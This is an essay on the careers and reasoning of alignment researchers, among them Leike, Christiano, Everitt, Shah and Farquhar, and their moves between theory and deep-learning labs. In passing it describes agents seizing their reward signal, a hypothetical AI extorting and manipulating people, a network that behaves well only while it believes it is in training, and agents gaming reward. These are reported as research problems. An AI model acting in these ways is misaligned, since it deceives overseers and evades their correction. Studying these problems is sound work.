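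Matching pennies shows how the three results fit together. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match, the second if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three, and the second could do better by showing tails more often. With suitable dogmatic priors, neither ever changes, because each expects hell for doing so. Two Thompson samplers, by contrast, end up close to an equilibrium in which neither could gain much by changing strategy alone, so both play nearly at random. Reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, the agents might settle on cheating for ever.

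*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) presents the result as purely theoretical, though a computer can approximate the strategies. In a longer version, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike, concede that the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Theorists still use Leike's other results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, cites his work on the problems caused by bad priors and on Thompson sampling as a remedy.

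### His reasons for leaving theory

Leike defended his approach in the thesis by arguing that a solution in principle is a crucial first step towards one in practice. He used chess as an analogy. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess by searching through possible continuations. No machine could search the whole game, but the same idea later helped Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion.

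The comparison with Shannon has a weakness, because alignment is largely about finding a reward that captures what people want. Shannon already knew what counted as winning, and in Leike's theorems the reward is also fixed from the start and the agent's task is to earn as much of it as possible. Leike took up the problem of finding the right reward when he moved to DeepMind, so he changed his research question as well as his method.

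He began his 2019 explanation with the *Nature* paper on DeepMind's Atari program DQN and then AlphaGo's victory, after which it became "pretty clear" to him that deep reinforcement learning was going somewhere. The two breakthroughs may have started him thinking, but they did not convince him at once. His thesis, finished eight months after AlphaGo's win, discusses both programs and still calls the path to human-level AI a matter of speculation. He then took a research post at the Future of Humanity Institute because, as he told Wiblin and Harris, he expected to concentrate on theory. He stayed for about six months before joining DeepMind.

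Leike also had specific doubts about DQN. In 2016 he acknowledged that neural networks easily outperformed programs based on AIXI. But DQN had no lasting memory of things that had left the screen, and it scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player must get past several obstacles before earning the first point. It also didn't need to learn caution, because a lost Atari game starts again, while a robot that drives off a cliff may not get another try. These were good reasons to doubt that DQN was close to AGI, but weaker reasons to ignore deep learning. By 2019 his argument no longer depended on a confident forecast. He told the Future of Life Institute that nobody knew whether deep reinforcement learning would scale up to AGI, so safety researchers should plan for the possibility that it would.

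His second reason was that his own tools did not work on these systems. The best-understood part of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent keeps a table with one entry for each situation and visits every situation many times. A video game has far too many possible screens for that, so the agent needs function approximation, which uses a formula with adjustable numbers to estimate the value of situations the agent has never seen. In DQN, this formula is a neural network.

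Leike said that simple approximations can fail in problems with only two states, and a standard example shows how. Rewards are always zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The program stores one number, $w$, and estimates the value of state A as $w$ and of state B as $2w$. State A leads to state B. If the program discounts future value by a factor of 0.9, then each time it moves from A to B it adjusts its estimate for A towards $0.9\times 2w=1.8w$. When it closes a tenth of the gap, the update is

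$$w \leftarrow w+0.1\,(1.8w-w)=1.08\,w.$$

If $w$ starts at 1 and the program keeps learning from this one move, $w$ passes 2,000 within a hundred updates, though the right answer is zero. Enough practice in state B would correct the error. But DQN, like many practical methods, learns about one way of behaving while following another, so it may not get the right mixture of practice. Leike noted that nobody had any guarantee that learning would converge for approximations as flexible as neural networks. Engineers could still often tune the systems until they worked.

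This is a strong argument against spending a career on convergence proofs for deep learning, which many able people had already attempted. But it does not rule out all theory. Everitt later showed that a researcher can study an agent's incentives without proving that the agent will learn to act on them. Leike partly accepted this in 2018, when he told Wiblin and Harris that people should work on safety theory but that he found it harder.

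He was more critical of his own theoretical work. AIXI had been useful as a rough picture of an advanced agent, one that learns a model of the world and plans with it. His mistake, he told the Future of Life Institute, was "getting lost in some of the technical details" that matter for publishing a paper but have little bearing on real systems. Many details in his thesis may fit that description. In one chapter, for example, he shows that Hutter's original definition of AIXI's expected reward does not correctly maximise reward, and replaces it. He described this as only a minor technical correction.

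Experiments offered quicker progress because deep reinforcement learning agents already existed, and a small team could start building on them immediately. In 2017 Leike and colleagues from DeepMind and OpenAI published their method for training agents on human judgements, which taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Leike's argument for experiments depended on whether today's systems could teach researchers something about more powerful future ones.

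That condition held better for some problems than for others. Anyone could watch a simulated robot pursue the wrong goal, but the problems closest to the original worry about AGI were the hardest to study by experiment. In 2016 Leike had written that existing agents were not capable enough to tamper with their own reward mechanism, and three years later he still thought that reward tampering and resistance to shutdown were hard to test. Both needed environments too complex for the agents of the time to learn in.

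### Three laboratories

Leike also thought that people working on alignment should be part of the project that builds AGI, which is why he went to a company rather than learning deep learning at a university. They would need to understand the technology in detail, and he did not believe that anyone could add safety late or that theorists could supply it from outside. He expected alignment to come from the overall training procedure more than from a clever change to one algorithm.

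DeepMind was just starting to build up its technical safety team when Leike applied. He told Wiblin and Harris that his case was unusual and that all three founders interviewed him. One of them was Legg, to whom Leike would have needed to explain little about his background. An ordinary machine learning employer might have focused on his lack of published work on neural networks.

Leike also had less to relearn than the word "retraining" suggests. DeepMind employed research engineers who were very good at building models and making them work, which freed researchers to think about conceptual questions. Leike described his days as reading papers, sitting in meetings, planning what to work on next and talking to engineers about implementation. He said researchers had to be able to program but did not necessarily do much of it. He had also kept up with the field while he was a theorist, and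 the introduction to his thesis discusses about a dozen papers that extend or analyse DQN. He needed to understand deep learning well enough to choose good experiments.

At DeepMind, Leike led the agent alignment team, which worked on reward models, networks that learn to predict human approval. In 2019 he said his team wanted to train agents that act in the world, while he thought much of the discussion at OpenAI centred on language models and systems that answer questions. Little more than a year later he joined OpenAI, where he was head of alignment from 2021 and worked on language models, including ChatGPT.

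In July 2023 OpenAI announced a project called Superalignment, led by Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI promised the project 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far and aimed to solve the alignment of superhuman AI within four years. Leike told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would not be enough, because it relies on people being able to judge what a system has done. He wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research itself. In 2016 he had written that nobody knew how to solve the problem even in theory, but he now thought the plan was "pretty likely going to work".

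The project lasted less than a year in that form. Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. He wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" at OpenAI and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This complicates his case for working inside the project that builds AGI. At OpenAI he was close to the most advanced systems and had a senior post and a public promise of resources, but he could not set the company's priorities. The experience evidently did not persuade him to work from outside, because he went straight to Anthropic, another company building frontier models, where he co-leads the Alignment Science team.

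### Everitt, Orseau and Hutter

Everitt had the same supervisor as Leike, and the two wrote a paper together in 2015. Everitt had studied mathematics at Stockholm University and, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, wrote a master's thesis there on universal induction in 2013. His first papers clearly about safety, from 2016, cover wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its reward signal, and agents that can rewrite their own goals.

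Everitt devoted his whole thesis to the dangers of AI, which Legg and Leike had each discussed at the end of theirs. A seminar notice from UCL ELLIS (2022), an AI research network at University College London, describes it as the first doctoral thesis fully focused on AGI safety. The university dates the thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, to 2019 (Everitt, 2019), but Everitt had joined DeepMind by April 2018, when *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) listed him at both institutions. He had worked with deep learning since at least November 2017, when he, Orseau, Leike and others published a DeepMind paper that tested deep reinforcement learning agents in small grid-like worlds.

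Everitt then found a kind of theory that avoids the obstacle Leike ran into. He draws an agent's situation as a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. If one arrow runs from the agent's action to the device that measures its performance, and another from the device to its reward, the agent may have an incentive to alter the device. If a designer removes either arrow, that route to a higher reward disappears. The analysis is the same whether the agent uses a table or a large neural network.

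Everitt and Ryan Carey of the Future of Humanity Institute founded a working group on such models in late 2020. One of its first papers, co-authored by Legg, gives exact tests for whether a diagram allows each of four kinds of incentive. The tests depend on the diagram being right, and they can't show whether a particular trained system will act on an incentive. Leike's experiments addressed a different question, and by 2019 DeepMind's AGI safety group had one team for incentives and another, Leike's, for training agents. Everitt (2025) was still announcing theoretical results from Google DeepMind in June 2025, including one on how much an agent must know about cause and effect to handle new tasks.

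Orseau came to similar problems by a different route. He finished his doctorate in 2007 and taught at AgroParisTech, a French institute, where he aimed to build a practical theory of AGI. In 2011 he and Mark Ring showed that some kinds of advanced agent would seize control of their own inputs to maximise reward. In MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), he explained that an agent that seeks knowledge would not do this, because it can't surprise itself with information it planted. However, his early version of such an agent could mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television for ever.

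He and Ring also addressed AIXI's position outside its world by treating the agent as a block of memory inside the world, which other processes could read and change. Orseau expected a huge number of attempts to crack and modify future AGI systems. This work shows that he studied safety problems before he did any work on deep learning, but it is weaker evidence that he feared AI. In the MIRI interview he discussed these failures as flaws in a theory of intelligence and did not mention human extinction. The blogger Alexander Kruel also questioned him between 2011 and 2013 for a series on AI risk. However, the list on LessWrong shows that Kruel approached many academics simply as experts, so being included doesn't show that Orseau was worried. He is a borderline member of the group.

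As late as September 2013, he considered deep learning a long shot. Asked which other research might lead to AGI, he named several methods before adding, "let's get bold", recurrent deep neural networks. He thought they would probably need an extra short-term memory as well. He also dismissed Levin search, which tries out programs in a systematic order, as not really practical. In 2018, after joining DeepMind, he and three colleagues published a search method that builds on Levin's idea, uses a neural network to guide the search, and has a proven limit on how many positions it will examine.

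It is hardest to say when Hutter became concerned. He had read about the dangers in Legg's thesis by 2008, but in 2012 he still treated AIXI's behaviour among people as an open question more than a worry. His papers on specific safety problems, written with Everitt, came later: one on wireheading in 2016, the survey of AGI safety in 2018, and an article on reward tampering in 2021. The order suggests that his students drew him into the subject at least as much as he drew them.

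At DeepMind, Hutter worked on some neural network research, including a 2022 study of which formal patterns different network designs can learn. He also kept working in his old field. The 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues, which builds on AIXI, lists him at both Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, and Leike at Anthropic.

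## From mathematics and theoretical computer science to OpenAI: Paul Christiano and others

Paul Christiano worked on experiments at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then left to return to theory, unlike Jan Leike, who gave up theory for experiments and did not go back. At OpenAI, Christiano became one of the principal architects of RLHF, the technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. His motives are easier to check than most because he had written about alignment for years and published his case for working on deep learning shortly before he joined.

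### A theorist with a second subject

Christiano studied mathematics at MIT. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist who taught him there, remembers him as one of the best undergraduates he worked with in nine years. Christiano's project for Aaronson's course grew into a joint paper on quantum money, banknotes that the laws of physics would make impossible to copy. He then went to Berkeley for a doctorate with Umesh Vazirani, who had also been Aaronson's adviser.

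Aaronson says Christiano did his doctorate in quantum computing while working part-time on AI safety. Christiano says it was in learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can learn from data. The title of his 2017 thesis, *Manipulation-resistant online learning*, is consistent with his account, though he may have started in quantum computing and switched to learning theory. Like Leike's theorems, the thesis did not require him to train a neural network.

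By April 2012 Christiano had posted a proposal on his blog for specifying the goal of a very powerful AI. Designers would define the goal as whatever a particular person would eventually write down after thinking for a very long time in a simulated setting, with as much computing power as they liked, rather than trying to write down human values themselves. The AI would have to work out what that person would conclude. Nobody could have built this, but his later work returned to the idea of defining good behaviour in terms of what a person would conclude with a great deal of help. He told TIME that in 2012 alignment made sense only to people who were preoccupied with the distant future of humanity or unusually enthusiastic about AI.

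Christiano was seriously worried, but less so than some. In 2021 he told Filan that the risk of failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10 or 20 per cent worse, averaged over futures where alignment succeeds and futures where it fails. In the worst failures he put the loss at close to 100 per cent. He pictured failure as a world where machines do almost all the work and people understand less and less of what is going on. Each person would be like a rich man with ten bad employees, who gives instructions that somehow never lead to anything and can't find out whom to blame.

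### The case for prosaic AI alignment

In November 2016, eight months after AlphaGo's victory, Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on what he called prosaic AGI, a system that could match human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Its builders would use existing learning methods with more computing power and data.

Christiano put the chance that AGI would be prosaic, meaning built without fundamentally new ideas, at more than 10 per cent. He had two reasons for giving this possibility more weight than its probability alone would justify. If AGI arrived soon, it would probably be prosaic, because there would have been little time for new ideas. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth about ten times as much if AGI came within 15 years as if it came later, because fewer other people would have worked on the problem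 by then. Even if AGI did need a new idea, it would probably still use many existing methods, so some of the work would carry over.

His next premise was that nobody knew how to align such a system. He expected its builders to use reinforcement learning, which requires a reward that a computer can easily calculate, and human wishes are far from easy to calculate. He imagined a company run by a reinforcement learning system trained to maximise profit. It would make cheaper widgets, but it might also sway governments and extort or manipulate people. Shareholders would gain from it as long as they controlled its hardware and reward signal, and the law could restrain it while it was still weak. He saw no way to make it represent the shareholders' interests once it became stronger than they were. Owners could agree to limit what their systems did, but anyone who dropped the limits would gain an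 advantage, and a few defectors might soon overtake the careful majority.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, later objected to this way of talking about reward. He thought that rewards shape how an agent thinks and need not become what it wants, so well-chosen rewards might produce an agent that does what people want. Christiano agreed that an agent trained on a reward need not be trying to get it, but answered that nobody knew how to choose rewards with the effect Turner described.

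Christiano also had to explain why anyone should start before the systems existed. He thought the existing alignment proposals depended very little on the details that engineers would settle later, and he put a limit on how much those details could matter. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends on one unknown design feature with four equally likely settings. Researchers who pick one setting to work on will be right one time in four, so knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most four times as effective. More generally, if the most likely setting has probability $p$, waiting would make the work at most $1/p$ times as effective. This limit holds only if the right design is among the options researchers are considering, but a prosaic AGI is among them by definition.

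The main premise has held up. A decade later, companies' most capable systems are still large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. Christiano was less accurate about how they would be trained, since they learn a great deal by predicting text before reinforcement learning begins.

Christiano's argument is about which systems researchers should have in mind, and it does not by itself imply that they should run experiments. He said at the time that the alignment proposals he found appealing were so undeveloped that nobody would know what experiments to run. Someone could have accepted every premise and continued to do only theoretical work, so the argument does not fully explain his move to OpenAI.

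### MIRI's objection

Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible. They believed people would have to understand intelligence much more deeply to build AGI safely, and would be in serious trouble if they built it before then. Still, MIRI (2016) announced in its May newsletter that half its team would look for ways to specify goals and guard against errors in advanced systems inspired by neural networks. The two sides disagreed more about the chances of success than about whether anyone should try.

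Christiano replied that it is very hard to establish that a problem has no solution, because one has to rule out every possible approach. Security experts have the same difficulty when they try to show that nobody can break into a computer system. He added that if MIRI was right, the world needed to know, so work on the problem would be useful even if it failed. Strong evidence that prosaic AGI could not be made safe might persuade AI researchers to change course, or governments and companies to coordinate.

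The second half of this reply is weaker than it looks. Christiano told Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, that the number of unsolved safety problems is little evidence of how hard they are. But then years of failed attempts would be little evidence too, and would hardly persuade a company to stop. He did expect clearer answers eventually, because he thought many theoretical problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. But a century may be too long, since in 2021 he gave even odds that within 40 years AI would at least double the speed at which people get things done.

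Bergal lists several other disagreements, including one about evolution. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans use contraception. Pessimists conclude that training an AI towards a goal may likewise produce a system with other goals. Christiano thought deliberate breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, and that people could probably breed friendly, docile animals a little smarter than themselves. Nobody has tried this, and the example only covers animals slightly smarter than people. He thought that was enough, because he wanted each generation of AI to leave the next at least as well placed as humans had been, and did not think humans had to secure the whole future themselves.

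The hope of learning from present-day systems depends largely on how quickly one generation replaces another. Christiano told Filan that AI would probably take between one and five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human workers obsolete. He guessed that Yudkowsky would think there was a good chance of it taking only a month. Researchers could study the weaker systems and find and correct their faults over a few years, but they would have little time to do so in a month.

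Christiano's goal was in one respect harder than MIRI's. MIRI hoped for a single, narrow system that would do something useful without destroying the world, whereas Christiano wanted aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, so that nobody would have a strong reason to choose the dangerous kind. He expected alignment to require extra work, but hoped that this work would grow more slowly than the systems themselves.

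### Iterated amplification

People can easily judge by results whether a robot has done a backflip. Christiano's harder example was an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and hope it works, or reject it and give up whatever the AI could have achieved. His answer was iterated amplification, also known as iterated distillation and amplification, which he was still developing in 2019. The method is meant to make the human judge more capable as the AI improves.

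Suppose an assistant can check ten pages of a contract for anything a client should refuse to sign, and a lawyer has to check a 300-page contract.

1. The lawyer splits the contract among 30 copies of the assistant, asks follow-up questions and combines the 30 reports into one answer. This is the amplification step, since the lawyer and the copies can together do something that one assistant cannot.
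2. Developers collect many such answers and train a new assistant to produce them directly. This is the distillation step. If it works, a single assistant can now check 300 pages.
3. The lawyer goes back to the first step with 30 copies of the new assistant, which can cover 9,000 pages between them.

After $n$ rounds of training, one assistant can handle $10\times 30^{n}$ pages. Without the training, a 9,000-page job would need 900 copies of the original assistant, and somebody would have to combine their reports in stages. The hope is that the assistant stays safe because every round trains it to imitate the answer a person would give with more time and help, so its judgement should remain an extension of the person's own.

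Mistakes can build up, however. If each copy is right 99 per cent of the time and the lawyer needs all 30 to be right, the combined answer is right with probability $0.99^{30}$, or about 74 per cent. An assistant trained to imitate that would be too unreliable to use in the next round. The lawyer could give each part to three copies and take the majority view. If the copies make their mistakes independently, the combined answer is again right about 99 per cent of the time. But copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes, so the lawyer would have to find ways of asking that don't all lead to mistakes on the same part.

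Some questions are also hard to split. A clause on page 12 may be harmless until someone reads it alongside a definition on page 280, and no copy sees both. The lawyer could ask every copy to list the definitions it finds and then compare the lists, but only after realising that such a trap was possible. Christiano sat on the board of Ought, a non-profit that studied whether groups of people could solve hard problems this way when each person saw only a small part. Bergal reports that Christiano expected the research to be useful even if human-level AI looked quite different from the systems of 2019.

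### Four years of experiments

Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and, according to Aaronson, helped start its safety group with Dario Amodei and others. He later ran the team that worked on aligning language models. His first project was the 2017 experiment that trained a simulated robot using human judgements. The experiment drew on earlier robotics research on learning goals from people.

Christiano spent four years on empirical work at OpenAI although, as he told TIME, his comparative advantage had always been in theory. He did not claim to be especially good at experiments. His reason was that hardly anyone was doing empirical research on alignment, and at OpenAI he could help it get started and carry out "some very basic stuff that really should happen". He saw training on human feedback as an early and natural step towards the solutions he had been thinking about.

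On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Christiano said that RLHF was simple compared with many ideas, that he had more or less expected it to happen eventually, and that his work had mostly made it happen sooner. He also said that it corrects some crude failures, such as a model predicting what a person might write next when its user wants help, but does not address most of the serious worries about alignment.

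Christiano came to RLHF through his worry about advanced AI, yet he believed that others would have found it without him. If he is right, the convergence account gains some support. Others could have wanted RLHF simply because it makes products more useful, but they might not have taken up the harder problems that he thought it left unsolved.

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 mainly because he wanted to return to theory. He also gave TIME some lesser reasons. Several of his collaborators had just left to found Anthropic, so he had less to gain from being at OpenAI. He had thought a little about policy, and believed that outside pressure on the labs would work better if it came from people who did not seem to favor one of them.

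Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley. One group at ARC tested whether new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had dangerous capabilities, and it later became the independent evaluator METR. Christiano's own research was theoretical but still about neural networks. He wanted a formal definition of a good explanation of a network's behaviour.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano described a network that behaves well only because it believes it is still in training. It might behave well in a million tests. A mathematical proof would start from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and deduce the behaviour step by step. Christiano doubted that anyone could prove much about a network of interesting size, so ARC looked for a looser kind of argument that kept the step-by-step structure. One step in such an argument would be that the network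 believes it is in training. A computer could then raise an alarm in any case where that step no longer held, even if no person could read the argument.

In 2023, ARC had four people working full-time on this research and, by Christiano's account, no beautiful results. He said that a doctoral student who spent two years on it might well prove nothing. He also thought more people should work on the usual method, opening up networks and studying their parts, than on ARC's.

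Christiano's return to theory suggests that he had treated experiments as a means to an end. In 2021, language models were improving quickly and he had led a team working on them, so someone who had come to OpenAI for deep learning itself would have had good reason to stay. Concern about AI may not have been his only motive for leaving, since he also preferred theory and thought he was better at it. He said there was a good chance that he would spend years on ARC's problem even if he cared nothing about alignment, provided his career was secure enough.

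He also gave these explanations in 2023, after ChatGPT had made RLHF famous and commercially valuable. By then he had some reason to present his years at OpenAI as groundwork for safety. His 2012 proposal and 2016 argument are better evidence, because he published both before he had a job at OpenAI to justify. They show that he was already worried and thought deep learning was the right target, but we have only his later account of why he chose experiments.

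### Other mathematicians

Two more mathematicians worked on human feedback at OpenAI after some contact with MIRI. Jacob Hilton wrote a doctorate in set theory at the University of Leeds. According to his profile from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, he worked at OpenAI on RLHF, scaling laws and interpretability before he moved to ARC. MATS's profiles list both him and Christiano as ARC's executive director, so one of the profiles is probably out of date.

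Hilton's earlier link to alignment is a piece of mathematics close to the work of Shane Legg and Leike. *Stationary algorithmic probability* came out of a MIRI workshop, and Hilton's list of posts on an online forum dates it to 29 April 2017. It is about which programming language to use when measuring the length of programs. The physicist Markus Müller had tried to avoid choosing one by hand. He imagined a random walk among computers, in which random bits go into one computer until they happen to make it imitate another, and the walk then moves to that one. If the share of time the walk spent at each computer converged, it would give each language a natural weight.

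Müller showed that his walk never settles. Someone at the workshop noticed that changing the odds of each move might get around one of his arguments. Hilton and a colleague then proved that a class of such changes would fail too. A short version of the proof uses symmetry. Any computer has infinitely many variants that differ only in how they label their outputs, and the walk treats all the variants alike, so each must get the same share of the time. Infinitely many equal shares add up to zero if each share is zero and to infinity otherwise, so the total can't be 1.

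This shows that Hilton worked on one of MIRI's problems before his first papers on deep learning, but a set theorist could enjoy the problem without worrying about AI. In 2022 he published a deep learning curriculum for people who wanted to align large language models. The curriculum makes his interest in alignment clear, but it came too late to establish why he entered the field.

There is less evidence about Nisan Stiennon, later the lead author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on training models to summarise text from human feedback. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists him among 13 people at a three-day meeting on logic, probability and reflection in Berkeley in November 2016, the same month that Christiano made his case for prosaic AI. Most of the participants had been to earlier workshops, so their interest was probably more than casual. But Stiennon was working at Google at the time and may already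 have known deep learning.

Neither man is therefore a documented case of someone who feared advanced AI before learning deep learning. But their histories show that MIRI's workshops exposed mathematicians to alignment before they worked at a lab. Leike's work on reflective oracles also came from a collaboration with MIRI. Although MIRI doubted that anyone could align deep learning systems, it may have helped supply some of the people who tried to do so.

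Mathematicians are still moving to AI labs. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto professor who won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, announced that he was joining OpenAI. He considers AI safety the most important issue of our time and a machine learning lab the best place to work on it, according to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (Nichols, 2026). Leike had given much the same reason for going to DeepMind.

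## Entrants from economics, philosophy and other fields, including through university labs

Jan Leike and Paul Christiano had both proved theorems before they trained a neural network. Nicholas Joseph, who later managed one of Anthropic's main model-building teams, had done no theoretical research when he decided that AI was dangerous, and he worked out what he could do about it afterwards. Several others also chose the problem first and found their technical work later, most of them through a doctorate in a university lab.

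### An economist who never became one

In the summer of 2016 Joseph was an intern at the charity evaluator GiveWell. He planned to take a doctorate in economics and then work on global poverty. A few people there told him he should worry about superintelligent AI. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he left thinking, "Wow, these people are crazy."

He kept arguing with them and with other people who shared the worry. He felt that he lost every debate, but he was not fully convinced. He says this went on for a few years before he decided to work in AI. The Org's *Nicholas Joseph*, an entry in a staff directory, dates his first AI job to December 2017, only about a year and a half after the internship. Either he remembers the period as longer than it was, or he took the job before he had fully decided. By then he had also found that his first plan, the economics route to poverty work, was longer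 and less likely to succeed than he had expected.

Joseph's job was at Vicarious, a company that had set out to build AGI and was moving towards robotics. He trained neural networks for computer vision and learned how to do machine learning research. He would have been happy to keep learning for a while, but the careers charity 80,000 Hours contacted him and urged him to work on safety directly. OpenAI rejected him twice. Vicarious let him spend half his time reading safety papers, and he summarized some for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of new research edited by Rohin Shah, a Berkeley doctoral student. OpenAI accepted his third application, and he joined its safety team in May 2020.

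Joseph entered the field because he feared advanced AI. He studied how quickly models were learning to write code, which worried him because a model that can program might eventually help to improve itself. About eight months later, the leaders of the safety team left, most of them to found Anthropic, and he followed. The new company had no code, and he turned out to be most useful at making training run faster. He then took over the five-person pre-training team. In pre-training, a language model gains most of its abilities by learning to predict enormous amounts of text, so his main job became making AI more capable.

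Joseph, the one well-documented case from economics, had meant to become an economist, but his Harvard degree was in computer science. His case is therefore weak evidence that economics supplied people to the labs. It is much better evidence of effective altruism's influence, since people at GiveWell raised the subject and 80,000 Hours urged him to act on it. He credited 80,000 Hours in an interview with the charity itself, but he does not seem to have been prompted, since his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had not realised that it influenced him so much.

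### Krueger in Montreal

David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he learned about deep learning in 2012 from the online lectures of Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers. He realised that the method might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. He chose to pursue deep learning a year before DQN first learned to play Atari games. Leike had chosen theory because he was unsure which technique would matter.

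He went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer. He was already concerned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and he wanted to know what the experts thought, hoping they would have good reasons not to be concerned. He found that hardly anyone was thinking about it, and that researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

In the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, a profile from his time at Cambridge, he also says he entered AI because he worried about existential risk. He made both statements years after entering the field. By the time he spoke to the committee, he was campaigning for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, so he had some reason to stress how early he had seen the danger. But the two accounts agree, and worrying about extinction would not have helped the career of a student in Bengio's lab.

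Krueger began training in Montreal in 2013 and was publishing on neural networks by 2014. He interned on DeepMind's safety team for part of 2018 but did not stay in industry. He took a faculty post at Cambridge in 2021 and later returned to Montreal. CIFAR's page *David Krueger* lists him as an assistant professor there, with a research chair awarded in 2025.

### Shah at Berkeley

Rohin Shah started his doctorate in program synthesis, the study of software that writes programs. According to *AI alignment with Rohin Shah* (Gilburt and Shah, 2020), he became convinced that building safe, aligned AI was very important, and he moved to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the start of his fourth year. That was in 2017, a year after the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the centre.

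The move is the earliest dated sign of Shah's concern about AI, though he may well have encountered the argument earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* describes him as co-president of Berkeley's effective altruism group in 2015–16 and leader of another university group the year after. Members of such groups often discussed AI risk, but many cared more about poverty or animal welfare, so his membership does not show when he began to worry about AI.

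One of Shah's early projects at CHAI applied neural networks to a problem in alignment. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, and its simplest version assumes that they pursue their goals perfectly. Shah explained the flaw in this assumption to Perry (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, using the example of a student who procrastinates and misses a deadline. A system that assumes the student planned perfectly may infer that students like missing deadlines. If it then pursues that goal, it will only reproduce what the student did, because it assumes the student's behavior was already optimal.

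A known theorem shows that the obvious repair, learning people's biases along with their goals, is impossible in general. Suppose Shah chooses an apple over an orange. He may value the apple at 1 and the orange at 0 and choose the option he values more, or he may value the apple at 0 and the orange at 1 and always choose the worse option. Both descriptions predict this choice and every other choice he makes, as long as the second reverses all the values, so more observations don't help.

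People do infer one another's goals, so they must be relying on further assumptions. Shah tried two such assumptions, that a person is often close to rational and that people plan in similar ways on similar tasks. He then trained neural networks to learn both how a person plans and what the person wants. When the person was biased, this could do better in simplified settings than assuming perfect planning. He did not think the results were great, and ended up leaning towards the view that the problem was too hard.

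His second objection, which better results would not have answered, was that values inferred from people's behaviour today may give strange answers in a changed world. If people could copy themselves as software, a rule of one vote each would let someone win an election by making millions of copies. Nobody's present behaviour reveals what they would want done about that. He came to prefer systems that do what people want at the moment and change as people's views change, which is close to Christiano's definition of alignment.

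Shah's dissertation addressed the same question using a different source of evidence. People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so an AI system can learn something about their preferences from the state the world is already in. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have taken care to walk round it.

Rohin Shah was leading one of DeepMind's two safety teams by the time of *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), and he was head of AGI Safety and Alignment there when he spoke to Wiblin in December 2025. His views had moved a long way from Krueger's. He knew of no compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically bad goals by default, but he thought this outcome plausible enough to justify a great deal of work, including his own career. Krueger told the Canadian committee that no existing approach to safety was technically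 adequate and that companies were in effect rolling the dice.

### Farquhar at Oxford

Sebastian Farquhar took a master's degree in physics and philosophy at Oxford. OATML's *Sebastian Farquhar*, a page from the Oxford research group where he retrained, dates his work on start-ups in the effective altruism movement to 2012. He also worked in strategy consulting and technology policy, including AI policy, before joining the group in 2017 for a doctorate under Yarin Gal. The page doesn't include when he first became concerned about AI or why he moved from policy to technical work. In MATS's *Sebastian Farquhar*, he says his main professional goal is to reduce the expected harm of catastrophic outcomes from AGI.

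That goal is hard to detect in his early papers, which look like the work of a reliability researcher. The first ones listed, from 2018, deal with networks that must keep learning after their owners delete old data, as a hospital might have to do for privacy. Without the old records, a network tends to forget what it learned from them. Much of his other doctoral work is about Bayesian neural networks, which estimate how uncertain their predictions are.

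The best known of his later papers, published in *Nature* with Gal and others, also began from uncertainty. It offers a way to catch a language model when it makes something up. In a simple version, a user asks the model the same question ten times and groups together the answers that mean the same thing. If a share $p_i$ of the answers falls in group $i$, the uncertainty in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i .$$

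Ten answers that all name Paris in different words form one group and give $H=0$. Ten answers spread evenly over five cities give $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, which suggests that the model is guessing. Grouping by meaning matters because comparing the wording would make the ten ways of naming Paris look like uncertainty. The test catches only arbitrary errors, so a model that gives the same false answer every time also scores zero, whether it has learned a falsehood or is misleading the user on purpose.

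Farquhar joined DeepMind's safety team in 2022. His work there is closer to the older alignment problems. ML Anthology's page *Farquhar, Sebastian* lists a 2025 paper he wrote with Shah and others about stopping agents from gaming their reward through multi-step plans.

### Ngo's work on concepts

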